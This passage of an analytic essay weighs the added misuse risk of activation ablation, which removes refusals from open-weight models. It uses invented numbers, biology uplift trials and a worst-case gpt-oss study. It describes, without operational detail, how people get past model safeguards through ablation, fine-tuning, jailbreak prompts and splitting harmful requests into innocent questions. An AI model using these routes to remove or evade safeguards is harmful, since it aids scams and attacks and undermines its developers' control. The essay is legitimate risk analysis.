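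Researchers could estimate the added risk by looking at models that the automated ablation tools didn't support at first. If copies with safeguards removed by fine-tuning appeared about as quickly and became about as popular as ablated copies of supported models, ablation would mostly be replacing fine-tuning. If nobody removed the models' safeguards until the tools supported them, ablation would be adding more risk.

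### Applying the marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. They designed the steps for decisions about models, but the steps also work for a method of altering models. The table applies the steps to one example, a person with little technical skill who wants a model to write scam messages.

| Step | Applied to activation ablation |
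|---|---|
| Identify the threat | An unskilled scammer uses an ablated model to write persuasive messages |
| Existing risk | Scammers already write messages by hand, trick hosted chatbots or download fine-tuned models |
| Existing defences | Spam filters, fraud checks by banks, and criminal law |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Wide uptake and some anecdotes of misuse, but no measured increase in scams |
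| Ease of defending against new risk | Filters can catch a message whoever wrote it, but nobody can recall a downloaded model |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Mainly how many scammers would have found another source of help |

The added risk can differ greatly between threats. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the weaknesses first. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but non-experts can make them far more easily once someone publishes an image model fine-tuned for the purpose.

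Kapoor and colleagues' second example supports the idea that ease of use can create risk even when the harm is old. It also shows that fine-tuning can provide that ease, since the convenient product was a fine-tuned model. Their judgement about software vulnerabilities may be out of date, because NPR reported in 2026 that the most advanced closed models were becoming good at finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

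### An example with invented numbers

The marginal risk of ablation depends on how many people succeed in causing harm because the method exists:

added successes = successes with ablation available − successes without it

Suppose 1,000 people want help with a harmful project, and 800 of them use an ablated model. Suppose also that 5% of people with a compliant model succeed, compared with 4% of those without one. Then 800 × 0.05 = 40 people succeed using an ablated model.

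If ablation didn't exist, suppose that 700 of the 800 would have found another source of help:

- 450 would have downloaded a model that someone else had fine-tuned.
- 150 would have used jailbreak prompts.
- 80 would have used a model that seldom refused in the first place.
- 20 would have fine-tuned a model themselves.

The other 100 would have had no help. If all these alternatives work as well as an ablated model, 700 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.04 = 39 people would have succeeded without ablation. The other 200 people do the same thing either way, so they don't affect the difference. Ablation therefore adds one success, although 40 people succeeded using an ablated model.

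The next table changes the assumptions. All the numbers are invented.

| What the 800 people would have done without ablation | Successes with ablation | Successes without it | Added by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 790 find an equally good alternative, perhaps because someone automates fine-tuning | 40 | 39.9 | 0.1 |
| 700 find an equally good alternative | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| 700 find a slightly worse alternative, with a 4.5% success rate | 40 | 35.5 | 4.5 |
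| 300 find an equally good alternative | 40 | 35 | 5 |

The third row shows why the quality of altered models matters. With the alternative, each person's chance of success is only half a percentage point lower than with ablation, but 700 people use it, so ablation adds 3.5 successes among them. That is more than it adds among the 100 people who had no alternative. So if hobbyists' fine-tuned models are worse than ablated ones, better quality could account for more of the added risk than easier access does.

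The example counts every success equally, but a few more successful biological attacks would be worse than a few more successful scams. The same calculation could therefore lead to very different decisions about different threats.

### How much does a compliant model help?

Ablation could give many people a compliant model they couldn't otherwise have had and still add little risk, if the model didn't help them cause harm. The best evidence on whether models give such help is about biology, and it is mixed.

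*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

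The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%), so the models had no detectable benefit on this measure. Participants often got incorrect DNA sequences and materials from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial doesn't show that models are useless to novices. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with access to models did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without access. In an analysis of all the tasks combined, which they added afterwards, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from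 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially.

These figures can be roughly applied to the invented example. Multiplying the 4% success rate by 1.42 gives 5.7%, so the 100 people who get help only because of ablation would add 1.7 successes. They would add 6.5 at the upper end of the interval and reduce the total by one at the lower end, because the model would have misled some of them.

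The trial compared people who had models with people who had none, so it also didn't test the effect of removing refusals. The models' safety filters were off, but turning off filters doesn't by itself remove trained refusals. The tasks required ordinary laboratory skills, so refusals may have mattered little. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

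Novices gained much more on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on difficult biology problems, with or without access to several hosted models. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and just over 17% with them, a little more than three times as high. The paper's larger figure, 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. On three of the four tests with results from human experts, novices with models outperformed the experts, who had less time and no AI.

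A biological attack would require someone to turn correct answers into careful work with real equipment, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This suggests that people could get a lot of sensitive biological help without altering any weights, which would reduce the risk that ablation adds. However, the figure comes from what participants wrote about their work, and those who didn't mention difficulty may not have tested the safeguards. Some participants also had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts, so ordinary novices might have had more trouble. In addition, the problems were test questions, and a model might refuse an open request for help with an attack more often.

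### Where refusals make a difference

Removing refusals helps only with requests that a model would have refused, so its effect varies from test to test. In the worst-case study of gpt-oss by Wallace and colleagues, the released model scored zero on one set of detailed questions about creating biological threats because it always refused. After the researchers removed its refusals and trained it further, it scored higher than human experts. Most of their other biology tests used harmless questions that the model seldom refused.

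The original model never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so ablation could not have added anything there. The model failed mainly because it managed its time poorly, used its tools badly or gave up too soon, and extra training on hacking exercises hardly helped.

Someone who understands a subject can often split a harmful project into questions that look innocent, so they may never need to remove a model's refusals. A novice is more likely to ask openly for what they want. Removing refusals therefore helps novices more, though they are less able to use the answers or notice mistakes in them.

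The study also gives a rough upper limit on how dangerous ablation could have made gpt-oss in August 2025. Ablation adds no knowledge, so an ablated copy should be no more dangerous than a copy trained to be as dangerous as possible. Even that copy mostly did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model. The comparison with other open-weight models is less certain, because the researchers didn't give those models the same training. They expect this to have made gpt-oss look more capable relative to them, which would mean that its release added even less risk than the comparison suggests.

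None of these studies measured whether altered models encourage users to cause harm. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the research consortium NCITE, told NPR that he worries more about this encouragement than about the information the models provide. He described cheerful replies that praised a user's idea of building a bomb. Ablation mostly preserves a chat model's friendly manner, so such replies may be a danger for an isolated person who is already considering violence. But a fine-tuned or jailbroken model could give similar replies, and there is no estimate of how often such conversations lead to harm.

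### How far open models trail closed ones

Ablation can only unlock capabilities that an open-weight model already has, so its effects are limited by how far open models lag behind closed ones. Estimates of this lag from 2026 range from about 3 months to a year.

Suppose a closed model first becomes able to give serious help with some kind of attack in January. If open models are four months behind, one of them will have the same ability in May. If they are a year behind, it will take until the following January. Either ablation or fine-tuning just to remove refusals can make that help available, but only once an open model has the ability.

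The gap between open and closed models therefore affects when removing safeguards becomes dangerous more than it affects how much risk ablation adds to that from fine-tuning. It also gives defenders some time. Security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models to find and fix vulnerabilities may stay ahead of attackers who use open ones.

Experiments soon become a poor guide to the risk as models improve. The laboratory trial used the best models available in mid-2025, and on any of these estimates, open models should have caught up with them by late 2026. The trial is therefore better evidence of what open models can already offer a novice than of the most they might offer in future.

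If models become much more helpful in the laboratory, the consequences could be serious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from models. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement about language models in general. Only part of any such increase would depend on removing refusals, and only part of that on ablation. Still, even a slightly easier way of removing safeguards matters more as models improve.

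### The technique, its publication and the release of weights

The risk from ablation is different from the risk added by publishing it, because someone else might well have found the technique if Arditi and colleagues had kept it secret. Deleting a concept's direction from a model was already an established idea. In 2023, other researchers had posted a demonstration that got past refusals by steering a model's activations. One of them argued in the comments on the April 2024 post that this demonstration had already shown much the same thing.

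Arditi and colleagues disputed this because the demonstration covered one prompt on one model, and they couldn't get the same approach to work reliably without making models less coherent. Still, several groups were working on closely related ideas, so the method would probably have been developed anyway, and publication probably just brought it into use earlier.

That makes the risk of publication smaller than the risk of the technique. Suppose that ablation adds five successful misuses a year, and that somebody else would have published it six months later. Publishing it then added about 2.5 misuses in total, while the technique itself goes on adding five every year. (These numbers are invented too.)

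Researchers also choose how much detail to publish. Wallace and colleagues described their dangerous training only in general terms and didn't release the altered models. Researchers can likewise report that refusal depends on one direction without providing software that removes it. Withholding the code would probably have slowed the spread of ablation a little, but the method is simple enough that other programmers could have written their own from the description.

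Releasing a model's weights is a much bigger decision than publishing either method, because it lets people use both methods on that model and the developer can't undo the release. The existence of ablation should change a developer's decision about whether to release the weights only if the developer had been counting on refusals being too difficult to remove by fine-tuning.

Publication also had benefits. It gave researchers strong evidence that studying a model's internal workings can lead to practical control over its behaviour, and over 400 papers have cited the work. Developers can use the method to test what their models will do without refusals, and other researchers have used the refusal direction to strengthen or restore safeguards. Some people also have good reasons to use models that don't refuse. NPR's examples include cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of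 terrorist attacks.

Arditi and colleagues hoped their work would also make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are, and so lead to better decisions about releasing these models. This is harder to confirm. The supervisor who changed his mind about demand thinks the paper probably did raise awareness, but doesn't know whether that changed anything. He believes the paper's effect on research outweighs its effects on misuse.

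The marginal-risk framework can't settle whether he is right because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks. But the available evidence favours publication, because the research benefits are visible and the method would probably have become public soon anyway. The weakest part of the original justification was the assumption that everyone who wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one. Researchers who discover an easier version of a known attack should expect it to attract people who never used the harder one.
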